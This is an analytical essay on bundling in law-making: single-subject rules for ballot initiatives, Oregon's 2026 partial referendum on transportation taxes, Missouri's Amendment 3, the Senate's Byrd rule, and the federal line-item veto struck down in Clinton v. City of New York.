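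Cooter and Gilbert answer that their critics really object to the single-subject rule itself. States are unlikely to repeal the rule soon, so judges need some way to apply it, and a test with an objective element should leave less room for ideology than the present ones. Sponsors would also know in advance how to write a measure that complies, which should mean fewer lawsuits. This defence is fair where judges already enforce the rule strictly, but it is weaker in Washington or California, where judges mostly leave packages to the voters and would have to start rejecting more of them.

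### How judges vote

Matsusaka and Hasen tested whether judges' politics affect their rulings. Their sample was 765 votes by appellate judges in 154 cases from 1997 to 2006 in California, Colorado, Florida, Oregon and Washington, according to the legal blog post *Judges political preferences seem to explain voting in single subject cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011). They used each judge's party affiliation to predict whether the judge would sympathise with an initiative's policy.

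In states with strict enforcement, judges upheld an initiative 42% of the time when they probably disliked the policy and 83% of the time when they probably liked it. In states with lenient enforcement, party affiliation made little difference. *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011) suggests, without accusing judges of cheating, that they vote politically when they have no neutral principle to guide them.

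Party is a rough guide to a judge's view of a particular initiative, and with five states it is hard to separate the effect of strict enforcement from other differences between their courts. Still, a gap of 41 percentage points is very large, and the pattern makes sense because a judge who upholds nearly every initiative has few chances to favour one side.

Gilbert (2011), in *Does Law Matter?*, found that the law has a large influence on how judges vote in single-subject cases. Gilbert used surveys to estimate how many subjects each proposition in a sample contained, then compared those counts with judges' votes. Judges were 78 percentage points more likely to find a violation in the proposition with the highest count than in the one with the lowest. Ideology also predicted votes, especially when a proposition was politically prominent or the law was unclear.

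The 78-point difference is between the two extremes of Gilbert's sample, so it doesn't show that law matters nearly twice as much as politics. The studies are compatible. Judges of any party can probably recognise an initiative that combines school holidays with prison sentences, but they can disagree about the health care and dog racing cases, and those are the cases that reach appeal courts. Gilbert's result gives some support to measuring subjects by survey, because if ordinary people's answers can predict rulings this well, "subject" has at least some shared meaning.

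### Can voters cope with a complicated measure?

Courts also defend strict enforcement as a protection against confusion. California's 1988 insurance measures are a good test of that claim, because Proposition 104 was one of five long, overlapping and partly contradictory initiatives on the same ballot. Consumer advocates backed Proposition 103, insurers or trial lawyers backed the others, and all sides campaigned hard.

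On election day the political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed voters about how they had voted, what they knew about the measures, and whether they knew which side the insurance industry or other well-known groups were on. Lupia called that last kind of knowledge a *shortcut*. Marshfield reproduces the results, which appear here as the percentage voting Yes:

| Proposition | Well-informed voters | Uninformed, with a shortcut | Uninformed, no shortcut | Result |
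|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 | 53 | 27 | Failed |
| 101 | 8 | 5 | 15 | Failed |
| 103 | 72.5 | 73 | 26 | Passed |
| 104 | 17 | 17 | 34 | Failed |
| 106 | 11 | 12.5 | 45 | Failed |

People who knew little about insurance law but had a shortcut voted almost exactly like people who had studied the measures, differing by at most 3 points. Those who knew little and had no shortcut differed from the informed group by 46 points on Proposition 103 and 34 on Proposition 106.

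The votes of people without shortcuts look more like caution than the mostly random choices Marshfield describes. This group gave every measure less than 50% support, including the one that informed voters strongly supported. That fits better with Marshfield's observation elsewhere that confused voters tend to vote No. Marshfield also finds that the votes of people with shortcuts accurately predicted the overall result. This holds for four of the five measures, but 53% of this group supported Proposition 100, which lost.

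The survey is good evidence that voters can cope with a long initiative if well-known groups fight over it in public. It is less useful to courts considering an initiative with a quiet campaign in which nobody has explained who benefits. Lupia noted that even in 1988 the insurers came close to undermining the shortcuts voters used.

It also doesn't answer the objection about forced choices. Shortcuts help people judge whether a package is better than the existing law, but voters still can't approve only part of it.

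### Drilling with vaping, abortion with transition care

In 2018 Floridians voted on a single question that banned both offshore oil and gas drilling in state waters and the use of electronic cigarettes in indoor workplaces. Florida's single-subject rule did not apply, because it covers only amendments proposed by initiative, as Marshfield's collection of the texts confirms. If it had applied, a court that had once found two subjects in "law or contract" would very likely have found more than one subject here. The question came from the Constitution Revision Commission, an appointed body that meets every twenty years and can send amendments straight to the ballot.

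The question passed with about 69% of the vote, above the 60% that Florida requires. Perhaps both bans would have passed separately, but the result doesn't show whether they would have, because a voter who cared about beaches couldn't reject only the vaping ban. Neither ban needed the other to work, so the commission could easily have asked two questions. It is hard to see why citizens should face a stricter rule than a commission that voters did not elect. The Swiss government argues that legislators should have more freedom because they need it to negotiate, but that would explain this combination only if some commissioners supported one ban solely in return for the other.

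Missouri's single-subject rule covers amendments proposed by the legislature, but it did not stop a controversial package in 2026. In 2024, voters had ended the state's near-total ban on abortion. Republican legislators then proposed Amendment 3, which would have repealed that decision, allowed abortion only in limited circumstances, and added a ban on gender transition procedures for minors to the constitution. The ACLU of Missouri, a civil liberties group, accused them of "repackaging the question" and combining unrelated topics. It sued to keep the amendment off the ballot or, failing that, to require an accurate description.

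Judge Daniel Green rejected the single-subject claim in September 2025. KBIA (2025) quotes him as ruling that transition care for minors is "closely related to reproductive health care". The ballot summary caused more trouble because the legislature's version did not mention that the amendment would repeal much of what voters approved in 2024. Secretary of State Hoskins rewrote the summary twice, and the Missouri Attorney General's Office announced that the second rewrite had removed the last legal barrier.

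In December an appeals court agreed with Green that the package had a single subject, reasoning that surgery or hormone treatment may affect the ability to reproduce and so may be connected with reproductive health care (quoted in KCUR 2025). Chemotherapy can affect fertility too, so the same reasoning could bring cancer treatment into an abortion amendment. The package would probably have failed Cooter and Gilbert's test, because few people need to know the law on hormone treatment to form a view on abortion.

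The challengers did better on the wording. The appeals court replaced Hoskins's summary with its own. According to the League of Women Voters, the new summary opened with the proposed repeal of the 2024 amendment "providing reproductive healthcare rights, including abortion through fetal viability" and ended with the ban on transition procedures.

Voters rejected Amendment 3 on 3 November 2026. Rosenbaum (2026) reports in *Missourians reject ballot proposal that would have re-imposed an abortion ban* that much of the campaign in favour had emphasised the transgender provision. Supporters evidently hoped it would act as a *sweetener*, a popular provision that helps an unpopular one to pass, in this case the abortion ban. One reason it failed to do so may be that Missouri already banned gender-transition care for minors by ordinary law, as KCUR noted. People who wanted that ban could vote No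 on the package and keep it, at least for the time being.

The defeat fits Marshfield's argument that voters can protect themselves in a hard-fought campaign. The court's summary may have helped by stating the repeal plainly, although Marshfield doubts that policing ballot titles does much good. But people who wanted the transition ban in the constitution and opposed the abortion ban couldn't vote for one without the other. A separate question might have given them what they wanted. Spoerre (2026), in *Missourians rejected another abortion ban. Republicans say they’re not giving up yet*, reports that anti-abortion Republicans are now looking for other ways to restrict access.

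### Removing a measure or dividing it

When a court finds more than one subject in an initiative, it almost always removes the whole initiative from the ballot. Sponsors lose the signatures they have collected, and voters can't approve even the popular parts. Marshfield suggests splitting the initiative into separate questions instead. A judge who finds a violation must already have identified the separate subjects, and so knows where to split the initiative.

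In 1996, Nevada's Supreme Court reviewed an initiative that proposed term limits for judges and other officials in a single question. The court considered this misleading and ordered the state to ask two questions the next time the measure appeared, one about judges and one about the other officials. It also dictated part of the explanation that voters would see.

Dividing an initiative into separate votes works best against riders. If a court divides the road repair from its tax exemption, voters can approve the repair and reject the exemption, whereas if it removes both from the ballot, they get neither. For Hasen and Matsusaka's two valuable projects, the remedies are equally bad because each project fails alone. For the bus service and its tax, dividing is worse than removing both, because voters can approve the service and reject the tax, leaving the town with buses it can't pay for.

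Judges should therefore divide a question only when its parts don't depend on each other, which is what Cooter and Gilbert's test tries to establish. The test is more attractive with this remedy than with removal. If a judge wrongly decides that two parts are unconnected, voters at least get to decide on both. (A mistake could still produce the unfunded buses. Where one part relies on another, a court could copy the Swiss treaty decrees and let the second take effect only if the first passes.)

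Sponsors who expect a court to divide a measure could abuse this remedy to get two questions on the ballot with one set of signatures. People who signed a petition for the whole package may not have wanted its parts separately. Marshfield would let sponsors withdraw a measure if they dislike the court's version, which protects sponsors but not the people who signed.

Removing part of a measure after the vote is riskier than dividing the measure beforehand. Hasen and Matsusaka warn that sponsors could add a sweetener to win the election and then leave the courts to remove it. Suppose voters approve a new prison only because the measure also gives them a tax rebate. If a judge later strikes out the rebate as a second subject, they are left with a prison that a majority didn't want. They could have rejected the prison if the two proposals had been put to separate votes.

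Colorado officials check for a single subject earlier, when they set a measure's title and before sponsors start collecting signatures. If they find more than one subject, the sponsors can remove material and resubmit the measure, usually without repeating the earlier stages of review. The abstraction problem remains, and Colorado's judges have complained about their own inconsistent rulings. But a sponsor who misjudges how broad a subject can be loses some drafting time and can still put the parts to voters as separate measures.

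## Oregon 2026, a popular veto of five sections of one law

Oregon petitioners can challenge part of a law without a judge or an official dividing it for them. Article IV of the state constitution, as reproduced by FindLaw, lets voters approve or reject "any Act, or part thereof". A petition needs signatures equal to 4% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and petitioners must file it within 90 days of the end of the legislative session. Under the same article, a petition against part of an act does not delay the rest. California, Washington and Maine also let petitioners refer part of an act to voters.

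In late 2025, opponents of the transportation law used this power against five of its 102 sections. Voters rejected all five in May 2026, and the other 97 stayed in force.

### What House Bill 3991 joined together

The law was a stopgap for the Oregon Department of Transportation (ODOT). Axios' *Oregon gas tax defeat leaves road funding crisis unresolved* reports that the department was $354 million short for the two-year budget that lawmakers took up in 2025. Oregon's gas tax does not rise with inflation, and it brings in less as drivers switch to electric cars. A much larger tax package failed in June 2025. Democrats then passed House Bill 3991 over Republican opposition in a special session that September.

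The bill raised four taxes and fees. The legislature's revenue and fiscal officers, Allanach and Beitel (2026), in *Referendum Petition 2026-302 Financial Estimate*, estimated what each increase would bring in if voters approved it:

| Increase | Change | Extra revenue a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel tax | From 40 to 46 cents a gallon | $104 million |
| Vehicle registration | $42 more a year for a passenger car | $157 million |
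| Vehicle title | From $77 to $216 for a passenger car | $130 million |
| Payroll tax for public transport | From 0.1% to 0.2% of wages, until 2028 | $118–124 million |

The first three figures are averages up to 2035, while the payroll tax increase would have lasted only until the start of 2028. ODOT would have received half the money from the first three, about $196 million a year, and counties and cities would have shared the rest.

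The remaining sections, summarised in *HB 3991 A Staff Measure Summary* (Brennan, 2025), required regular audits of ODOT, let the governor appoint its director and gave legislators closer oversight of large projects. They also ended a tolling programme and gave more money to roadside rest areas. Owners of electric and hybrid cars would have to pay either by the mile or a flat fee of $340 a year. Trucks would get simpler tax tables, and later a diesel tax in exchange for lower charges per mile.

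Several groups therefore had something to gain besides road funding. The state's trucking association supported the bill because it simplified taxes, which the association had wanted for years, according to VanderHart's (2026) *Oregon Gov. Tina Kotek now wants to scrap her newly passed transportation bill*. The Oregon Governor's Office credited the accountability measures to Bruce Starr, the Republican leader in the Senate. Starr voted against the bill in committee and later became one of the three chief petitioners against its taxes.

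### From petition to ballot

Republicans had first tried to put the whole law to a vote. An amendment requested by Senator Bonham, in the Oregon Legislature's *Proposed Amendments to House Bill 3991* (2025), would have sent the entire act to voters at the next general election, where a No vote would have had the same effect as full repeal. Lawmakers did not adopt it, which left petitioners to choose what to challenge.

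The session ended on 1 October, which started the 90 days. Governor Kotek waited until 7 November to sign the bill. VanderHart's *How hikes to Oregon gas taxes and fees ended up on the ballot* (2026) describes the delay as an attempt to hold up the petitioners. By the time officials cleared the petition for signatures on 12 November, 42 of the 90 days had passed.

Ballotpedia's *Oregon Referendum 120* records that Starr, Representative Ed Diehl and the anti-tax campaigner Jason Williams submitted 250,949 signatures in December. Ryan reports that officials checked 191,828 of them and found 163,451 valid, more than twice the 78,116 required. The five sections, which contained the four increases, were then on hold until the vote. The rest of the law took effect on 1 January 2026, although some of its provisions start later.

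A week later Kotek asked lawmakers to repeal all of it. An opinion from 1935 made this legally doubtful. The governor at that time had wanted to repeal a law instead of defending it at the ballot box, and the attorney general answered that lawmakers cannot defeat the people's right to a referendum by repealing the act in question, according to Willamette Week's *AG's opinion raises questions about transportation tax repeal* (2026). The legislature's lawyers at first thought repeal was possible but later concluded that it would be unconstitutional, as the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Responds to Legal Analysis on Transportation Repeal* acknowledges.

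Without some rule protecting the vote on a referred law, even one its own sponsors no longer want, lawmakers could repeal the law whenever a petition qualified and pass a similar one after the election. The 1935 reasoning is much less convincing for the 97 sections that nobody had referred, since repealing the audits, for example, would not have taken any question away from voters.

Lawmakers could still change the date, and they moved the vote from November to the primary election on 19 May (Leoni, 2026, *SB 1599 A Staff Measure Summary*). Most Democrats said ODOT needed an early answer. Senate President Rob Wagner, a Democrat, admitted that politics was also a factor, because Kotek and many legislators were up for re-election in November. The petitioners, who had chosen the content of the question, sued and lost, so the majority they opposed decided when voters would answer it.

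### What voters removed and what they kept

More than 83% voted No, Dole (2026), in *Gas tax failure*, reports. Even in the Portland area, which has often supported tax measures, 75% did. The result divided the law like this:

| Provision | After the vote |
|---|---|
| Higher fuel tax, registration fees, title fees and payroll tax | Removed |
| Audits and closer oversight of ODOT | In force |
| End of the tolling programme | In force |
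| $30 more a year to register electric cars and cars that do at least 40 miles per gallon | In force |
| $3 million more a year for rest areas | In force |
| Per-mile charge or flat fee | From July 2027 for existing electric cars, January 2028 for new ones and July 2028 for hybrids |
| Simpler truck taxes | From July 2027 |
| Diesel tax for trucks, with lower charges per mile | From July 2029 |

This result was close to ideal for the petitioners. Diehl, like Stark, had wanted to keep the audits, according to the Banks Post's *Oregon Gov. Kotek calls for repeal of transportation funding package she championed*. In Oregon they could stop the taxes without giving up the audits, which would not have been possible in a Swiss referendum.

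The audits may also help people who want higher taxes later. After the vote, an interviewer asked ODOT's finance head, Daniel Porter, about Oregonians who don't trust the department with more money. Porter answered that the accountability measures were never part of the referendum and are in place today (Hernandez 2026, *ODOT reflects on failed gas tax and future of transportation funding*). Repealing the whole law would have removed one of the few things ODOT can point to when it next asks for money.

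The harder objection is that the veto undid only one side of a bargain. Truckers kept their simpler taxes, but the Democrats who had agreed to them lost the revenue the bill was meant to raise. Gilbert warned that courts can cause the same problem when they remove part of a deal and leave the rest. The objection doesn't work against Starr, who had never promised to vote for the taxes in return for the audits. It is stronger when applied to future bills, because a majority that expects petitioners to strip out its taxes has less reason to include other people's favourite provisions in the same bill.

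### The cost of keeping the rest

Kotek argued for full repeal, saying the rest of the law would give ODOT new duties without the money to carry them out. She told transport officials and advocates in January, in the *Oregon Transportation Forum Address* (2026), that "a partial fix that late in the biennium solves nothing."

Carrying out the whole law would cost $9.8 million in the 2025–27 budget, according to the legislature's estimates, which Allanach and Beitel attached to their analysis. About $3.6 million of that was for setting up the per-mile charge and $3.3 million for the diesel tax, mostly for computer systems. The audits accounted for around $0.8 million. Another $0.8 million was for staff to distribute the extra payroll tax, whom ODOT would not need without that tax. Excluding those staff, the costs come to about $9 million, so full repeal would have closed less than 4% of January's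 $242 million budget gap.

Nearly all of the gap came from missing revenue, which repeal could not bring back. The original bill would have raised $791 million in 2025–27, including about $290 million for ODOT, nearly enough to cover the department's shortfall of about $300 million. The gap then narrowed to $242 million because hundreds of employees, including engineers and maintenance workers, had left out of fear for their jobs.

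Kotek's argument is stronger for the years after 2027, because some of the surviving sections depend on the rejected ones. The per-mile charge for electric cars is 5% of the fuel tax on a gallon, so it would have been 2.3 cents with the 46-cent tax that voters rejected, and is 2 cents with the old tax. The flat fee is still $340, so it now saves money only for people who drive more than 17,000 miles a year, rather than about 14,800. Even at the higher rate, the legislature expected the new system to lose $42.6 million in 2027–29, mainly because drivers who join it stop paying other fees. It would begin to bring in substantial money only in the 2030s.

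The truck taxes have a similar problem. From 2029 trucks will pay tax on diesel, and the law cuts their per-mile charges by about 28% to make up for it. Lawmakers calculated that cut for a diesel tax of 46 cents and expected the changes to raise about $18 million after costs in 2029–31. At 40 cents, the diesel tax raises roughly $42 million less, which turns the gain into a loss of about $24 million. Lawmakers have until 2029 to correct this, and the sums are small beside the rest of the highway budget. But none of this appeared in the ballot question, and a voter who studied only the five sections would not have known that the per-mile charges depended on them.

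Oregon therefore faced something like the unfunded bus service, though in a mild form. ODOT's budget already included jobs and spending that the new taxes were meant to cover, and lawmakers fixed this before the vote. According to ODOT's *House Bill 3991*, two bills in the 2026 session dealt with a $297 million shortfall in maintenance and operations. That figure is higher than the one Kotek gave in January. Lawmakers made some cuts and took money from other transportation programmes and projects. Vacant posts covered part of the gap, and ODOT avoided layoffs.

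These measures keep core services going until the end of 2027, when the same problem returns. Counties, cities and transit districts also lost money they had expected, and Dole reports warnings of steep cuts to public transport. Kotek has set up a working group to prepare a new package for the 2027 session. It first met on 1 May, before the vote, which suggests that few people were confident of a Yes.

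### Why voters said No, and to what

The petitioners took apart the legislature's package and made a smaller one of their own, which put four increases to voters as a single question. The increases would have fallen on different people. Someone who buys 500 gallons of petrol a year would have paid $30 more in fuel tax. Registering a car would have cost $42 more, and buying one would have cost $139 more. A worker earning $60,000 would have paid an extra $60 in payroll tax, whether or not they owned a car.

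People generally called the measure "the gas tax", but the fuel tax would have raised the least money of the three road increases and cost the driver in this example the least of the four. The result doesn't show whether voters disliked the fuel tax most anyway, perhaps because petrol stations display their prices in large numbers, or minded the title fee more, which nearly tripled.

A bus passenger in Portland might have wanted only the payroll tax. Even if every Yes voter had supported that tax in a separate vote, it would have also needed the support of about 40% of No voters to pass. That seems unlikely, so separate questions would probably have produced four defeats. The margins could still have been very different, and Kotek's working group would now know which tax to try again and which to drop.

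Petitioners could have asked four questions by circulating four petitions. This would have required more paper but not necessarily more supporters, since the same people could have signed all four. But they had no reason to do so, because a single question let everyone who hated any one of the increases vote against all four. Petitioners can also use riding in reverse, getting a tolerable tax repealed by bundling it with several hated ones. There is no evidence that Starr, Diehl and Williams intended this. They campaigned against new taxes in general, so they had reason to include all four.

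However, the petition left out the $30 increase for electric and fuel-efficient cars, the per-mile charge and the new diesel tax, which drivers also pay. Voters who objected to those charges could not vote against them.

Fuel prices are the main rival explanation for the size of the defeat. The war in Iran had pushed them up sharply by the spring, and the head of a union representing ODOT workers told Dole that they had risen by 40%, and in some places 50%. Regular petrol cost $5.39 a gallon at one Portland station in March. Another six cents would have added about 1%, but the timing was terrible. Kotek said the war had made the measure "nearly impossible for voters to support".

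It can't be the whole explanation, because Dole notes that the measure was already in trouble before the war. Porter recalled a similar defeat for a fuel tax in about 2000. Nobody ran a campaign for Yes in 2026, while the petitioners' committee had raised about $243,000 by April. Lawmakers had also made a No vote less frightening by finding the money to avoid layoffs. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, they had improved the fallback just before asking voters to choose the measure over it.

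In November 2026 the eastern Oregon city of La Grande voted on a local fuel tax of 5 cents a gallon, with nothing else attached, and about 70% voted No, according to OPB's *La Grande's gas tax defeat echoes Oregon's rejection of state transportation funding* (2026). In May, most counties in eastern Oregon had rejected the statewide package by more than 90%. So a fuel tax can lose badly without being bundled with other fees, though perhaps not quite as badly. The comparison is rough, because La Grande would have spent the money on its own potholes and the two votes were six months apart. On the day of the La Grande vote, Oregonians re-elected Kotek with 52% of the vote, which makes it hard to read the May result as a verdict on the governor.

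### Making the whole law fall with a part

Severability usually comes up in court. Under Oregon's general rule, a judge who strikes down part of a statute leaves the rest in force unless the statute provides otherwise, the rest depends so heavily on the lost part that lawmakers would clearly not have passed it alone, or the rest cannot work without it. A judge applying this rule to House Bill 3991 would surely have kept the audits. The decision on the truck taxes would have been harder, since Democrats may have agreed to them only as part of a bill that raised money.

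In a referendum on part of an act, petitioners choose which sections go to voters. If voters reject those sections, the rest of the act stands, and nobody asks whether it would have passed by itself.

A legislature that wants to prevent this could include an *inseverability clause*, which voids the whole law if a particular part is voided. House Bill 3991 could have included a section repealing everything else if voters rejected any of the tax increases. Petitioners could still have referred only five sections, but a No vote would have undone the whole law.

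Suppose a voter loses 3 from the tax increases and gains 2 from the rest of the law. In the vote Oregon actually held, a No result leaves this voter 2 ahead and a Yes result leaves them 1 behind. With an inseverability clause, a No result leaves them at zero. They still vote No, because zero is better than −1, but they lose the audits. Among voters with the same tax loss, the clause changes the votes only of those who value the rest of the law at more than 3. About 40% of Oregon's No voters would have had to switch to save the taxes. It seems very unlikely that so many valued the audits and truck tables that highly, so the clause would most likely have led voters to reject the whole law.

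The clause might have worked earlier by discouraging the petition, because Starr would have had to risk the accountability measures to attack the taxes. Whether this is fair depends on why the provisions were combined. If each side gave something up, the clause protects the exchange. But a majority could also use the clause for riding, by filling a bill with popular provisions that are unrelated to its taxes and that voters would lose if they rejected the taxes.

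The Oregon Supreme Court dealt with a more aggressive device in *Bernstein Bros. v. Department of Revenue*. The legislature had passed a temporary tax in sections 1 to 8 of a bill. Under section 9, the tax would become permanent if opponents referred "this act" to voters and lost. No one sought a referendum. As the dissenting judges describe the decision, the majority accepted that section 9 was meant to discourage a referendum and would have struck it down if it had succeeded. But the majority found that opponents could have avoided referring "this act" by referring only sections 1 to 8. The dissenters replied that no reasonable lawyer would have advised a client to rely on that. They thought the threat had worked, and would have voided the law.

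An inseverability clause is milder, since it imposes no penalty for losing and a successful petition only restores the old law. But a successful petition also removes provisions the petitioners never challenged. A court that took the dissenters' view might object to that too, especially because the constitution expressly allows a vote on part of an act.

Lawmakers could avoid most of this by tying together only the provisions that depend on each other. They could have made the cut in truckers' per-mile charges conditional on the 46-cent diesel tax, and the extra money for rest areas conditional on the higher fuel tax. The audits, which cost little and work at any tax rate, could have taken effect regardless. Voters would then have rejected the taxes without leaving a miscalculated truck tax in place, and petitioners would have had no reason to fear losing the parts they liked.

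## Omnibus bills and the line-item veto in the United States

Oregon's voters could reject five sections of a law and keep the other 97, but an American president cannot veto part of a bill. The Constitution allows a president to sign a bill or return all of it to Congress, and one bill can cover a large part of what the federal government does.

### One signature for a whole budget

Donald Trump signed a very large omnibus bill on 4 July 2025. According to the official summary, Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), the law cuts taxes, changes spending across the government and raises the limit on federal debt. The part on agriculture alone makes some states pay part of the cost of food aid, increases price support for sugar, withdraws money for protecting old-growth forests and compensates ranchers for the loss of unborn livestock. Ballotpedia's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* also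 lists about $150 billion for defence and national security, and gives the rise in the debt limit as $5 trillion.

Trump had pressed for this bill and did not want to veto it. But a president who wanted the tax cuts and objected to the changes in food aid would have had to accept both or neither. The fallback after a veto was also unattractive, because many tax cuts from 2017 were about to expire and the Treasury was nearing its borrowing limit. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, a bad fallback lets the drafters add more to the bill.

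Bundling weakens a veto even when the existing law is tolerable. *The Item Veto's Sting* (Brown 2012) models a governor who judges a law by its straight-line distance from their ideal law. Suppose the governor wants pollution limits 4 steps tighter than they are now and drug sentences 3 steps lighter. The legislature also wants pollution limits 4 steps tighter but wants sentences 2 steps heavier, and it puts both changes in one bill.

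| Outcome | Distance from the governor's ideal on pollution | Distance on sentences | Overall distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of the whole bill | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Bill signed as it stands | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Sentencing part struck out | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Since 4² + 3² = 5², the governor is exactly as far from their ideal with the bill as without it. In Brown's model an indifferent governor signs, so the legislature gets everything it wants and the governor gains nothing. A governor who could strike the sentencing part would be 2 steps closer to their ideal.

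Earlier theorists thought such cases were rare. Brown tested this by simulating 100,000 negotiations for each number of issues, with the governor, the legislature and the existing law in random positions.

| Unrelated issues in the bill | Negotiations in which an item veto helps the governor | Change in the governor's average gain | Change in the legislature's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | None | None |
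| 2 | 50.5% | +38.4% | −21.7% |
| 3 | 75.3% | +68.8% | −30.4% |

When Brown used positions estimated from the voting records of members of Congress, an item veto still raised the governor's gain by about 35% when a bill covered two issues. Bundling also had a benefit in the simulations, since about a third of negotiations over one issue ended in stalemate but almost none over two issues did.

Brown warns that the model may be less relevant to budgets, where a failure to agree can shut down the government instead of leaving the old policy in place. Yet 30 of the 44 states that Brown counts as having an item veto allow it only for spending bills.

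Presidents sometimes veto a large bill over a small clause. Gerald Ford vetoed a $3.3 billion military bill because it required the government to give Congress advance notice of base closures. Congress changed the clause but not the spending, and Ford signed the new version. The veto worked because Congress cared more about the money than the clause, and because both sides had time for a second attempt.

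### What the Senate removed in 2025

Senators can block parts of a bill more selectively than the president can, but only before it passes. The 2025 act went through *reconciliation*, a procedure for budget bills that limits debate, so a bill can pass by a simple majority instead of needing 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Legislators are therefore tempted to add unrelated provisions. In 1985 Senator Robert Byrd complained of 122 extraneous items in a single reconciliation bill, and the Senate adopted what became the *Byrd rule* to keep such items out.

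*The Senate's Byrd Rule* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) sets out the rule's six tests. One excludes provisions that change neither spending nor revenue, and another excludes those whose budgetary effects are "merely incidental" to their other purposes. A senator has to object to specific text. If the presiding officer upholds the objection, that text is removed and the rest of the bill stays before the Senate. Senators need 60 votes to keep the text.

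Most of the screening happens earlier, when the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, reviews drafts. In June 2025 the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, ruled against provisions on Medicaid, abortion funding, food aid, immigration enforcement and clean energy credits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Byrd droppings* (2025). The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, also used the Byrd rule to remove the bill's title, since a title has no effect on the budget.

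This test checks whether a provision concerns money, not whether it has support or belongs with the rest of the bill, so a single bill can cover sugar, defence and the debt limit. Drafters can also attach money to a policy so that it passes the test, as they did with a proposed moratorium on state laws about artificial intelligence.

The House had passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz's version instead made a "temporary pause" in enforcement a condition of receiving extra federal broadband money, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* explains. MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, accepted his version, a decision that Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) calls a surprise.

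The Byrd rule had not removed the moratorium from the bill, but an ordinary amendment did. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican opponent, agreed on a compromise with Cruz but then abandoned it and moved to strike the provision. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted with the 99, so the count overstates how many senators had objected to the moratorium. Later that day the rest of the bill passed only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie.

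The moratorium had already passed the House inside the larger bill, and it might well have become law with everything else if nobody had been able to force a separate vote on it. But once the two chambers agreed on a text, nobody could remove anything more, and Trump received what was left as a single bill.

### Clinton's 82 cancellations

In 1987, Ronald Reagan asked for the line-item veto that 43 governors had, so that presidents could cut "items that would never survive on their own" (quoted in Holtz-Eakin, 1988, *The Line Item Veto and Public Sector Budgets*). Congress tried to give presidents a similar power with the Line Item Veto Act of 1996, which took effect in January 1997.

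*The Line Item Veto Act After One Year* (Davis and Rafferty, 1998), a report for the Congressional Budget Office, describes how the act worked. The president first had to sign the whole bill. Within five days, not counting Sundays, the president could then send Congress a message cancelling amounts in the annual spending bills, new spending under permanent programmes, or tax breaks that helped 100 or fewer beneficiaries. The president had to certify that each cancellation would reduce the deficit without impairing essential government functions or harming the national interest.

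A cancellation took effect as soon as Congress received the message. Congress could pass a bill to reverse it, but the president could veto that bill, so a reversal normally needed two-thirds of both chambers. The *lockbox* then lowered the limits on total spending by the amount saved, so Congress could not spend the money on something else.

The act covered only money, so a president could not have used it against the House's version of the moratorium on state AI laws, which was a policy with no funding attached.

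Bill Clinton made 82 cancellations in 11 laws in 1997. They would have saved about $355 million in 1998 and just under $1 billion over five years. Congress and a court reversed some of them, which reduced the five-year saving to less than $600 million. The federal government was spending nearly $1.7 trillion a year at the time.

The most contested cancellations removed 38 military construction projects worth $287 million. Clinton gave the same three reasons for every project, one of which was that design work had not started. He admitted that some of the information was out of date, and a speaker at a House hearing pointed out that over 85% of the money was for projects in the administration's own five-year plan. Congress passed a bill to restore all 38. Clinton vetoed it (Clinton, 1997, *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval Legislation*), but Congress overrode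 the veto in February 1998. A court had already annulled another cancellation, which affected federal pensions, because the act did not cover it. Congress and the courts had therefore reversed 39 of the 82 cancellations within six months of the last ones.

A single year provides limited evidence, and 1997 was unusual. Clinton and Congress had just reached a balanced budget agreement after more than two years of negotiations, and Clinton may not have wanted to upset it. The lockbox may also have discouraged large cuts, because Clinton could not spend the savings on his own priorities either.

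The size of an "item" depended heavily on how Congress had itemized the spending. For 75 of the 82 cancellations, Clinton relied on an amount listed in the report that accompanied a spending law, while the law itself might give only a larger total. The act therefore let the president cancel smaller amounts than those specified in the text of the law. Congress kept control over which tax breaks could be cancelled. If a tax law included an official list of these breaks, the president could cancel only those on the list, or none if the list was empty. The two budget laws of 1997 listed 80, of which Clinton cancelled two.

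### Why the Supreme Court struck the act down

Two of Clinton's first three cancellations led to the case that ended the act. One removed a clause excusing New York from repaying as much as $2.6 billion to the federal government over its taxes on health care providers. Clinton objected that the clause treated New York differently from every other state. The other removed a tax break for people who sold food-processing plants to farmers' cooperatives. A group of Idaho potato growers had hoped to buy such plants, and they sued.

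In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Line Item Veto Act was unconstitutional. A veto returns an entire bill before it becomes law, whereas a cancellation under the act affected only part of a law after the president had signed it. In the majority's view, Clinton had therefore amended two acts of Congress by repealing a portion of each, which the Constitution gives presidents no power to do alone. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the result was a law "whose text was not voted on by either House".

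Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting on this point in the same Supreme Court case, saw "not a dime's worth of difference" between letting the president cancel a spending item and letting the president decide whether to spend the money. He is right that the practical effect can be the same, since Congress could have written "up to $10 million, if the president sees fit" beside every project. The majority replied that earlier laws of that kind had not let presidents change the text of a statute. It expressed no opinion on whether item vetoes are wise, but said that creating one would require a constitutional amendment.

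The argument about an unapproved text would also count against Oregon's referendum, because no legislator voted for a law consisting of only the 97 surviving sections. But Oregon's constitution expressly allows a vote on part of an act.

### What happened to state budgets

Governors have used item vetoes for much longer than Clinton did. If cutting items reliably reduced spending, state budgets should show it.

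Holtz-Eakin examined 48 states, all but Alaska and Nebraska, from 1966 to 1983. He first compared each state's average budget over the whole period, allowing for differences in income, population, federal grants and the state's own finances. States with an item veto did not spend or tax significantly less. In the simplest comparison, the only clear difference was higher capital spending in the item-veto states.

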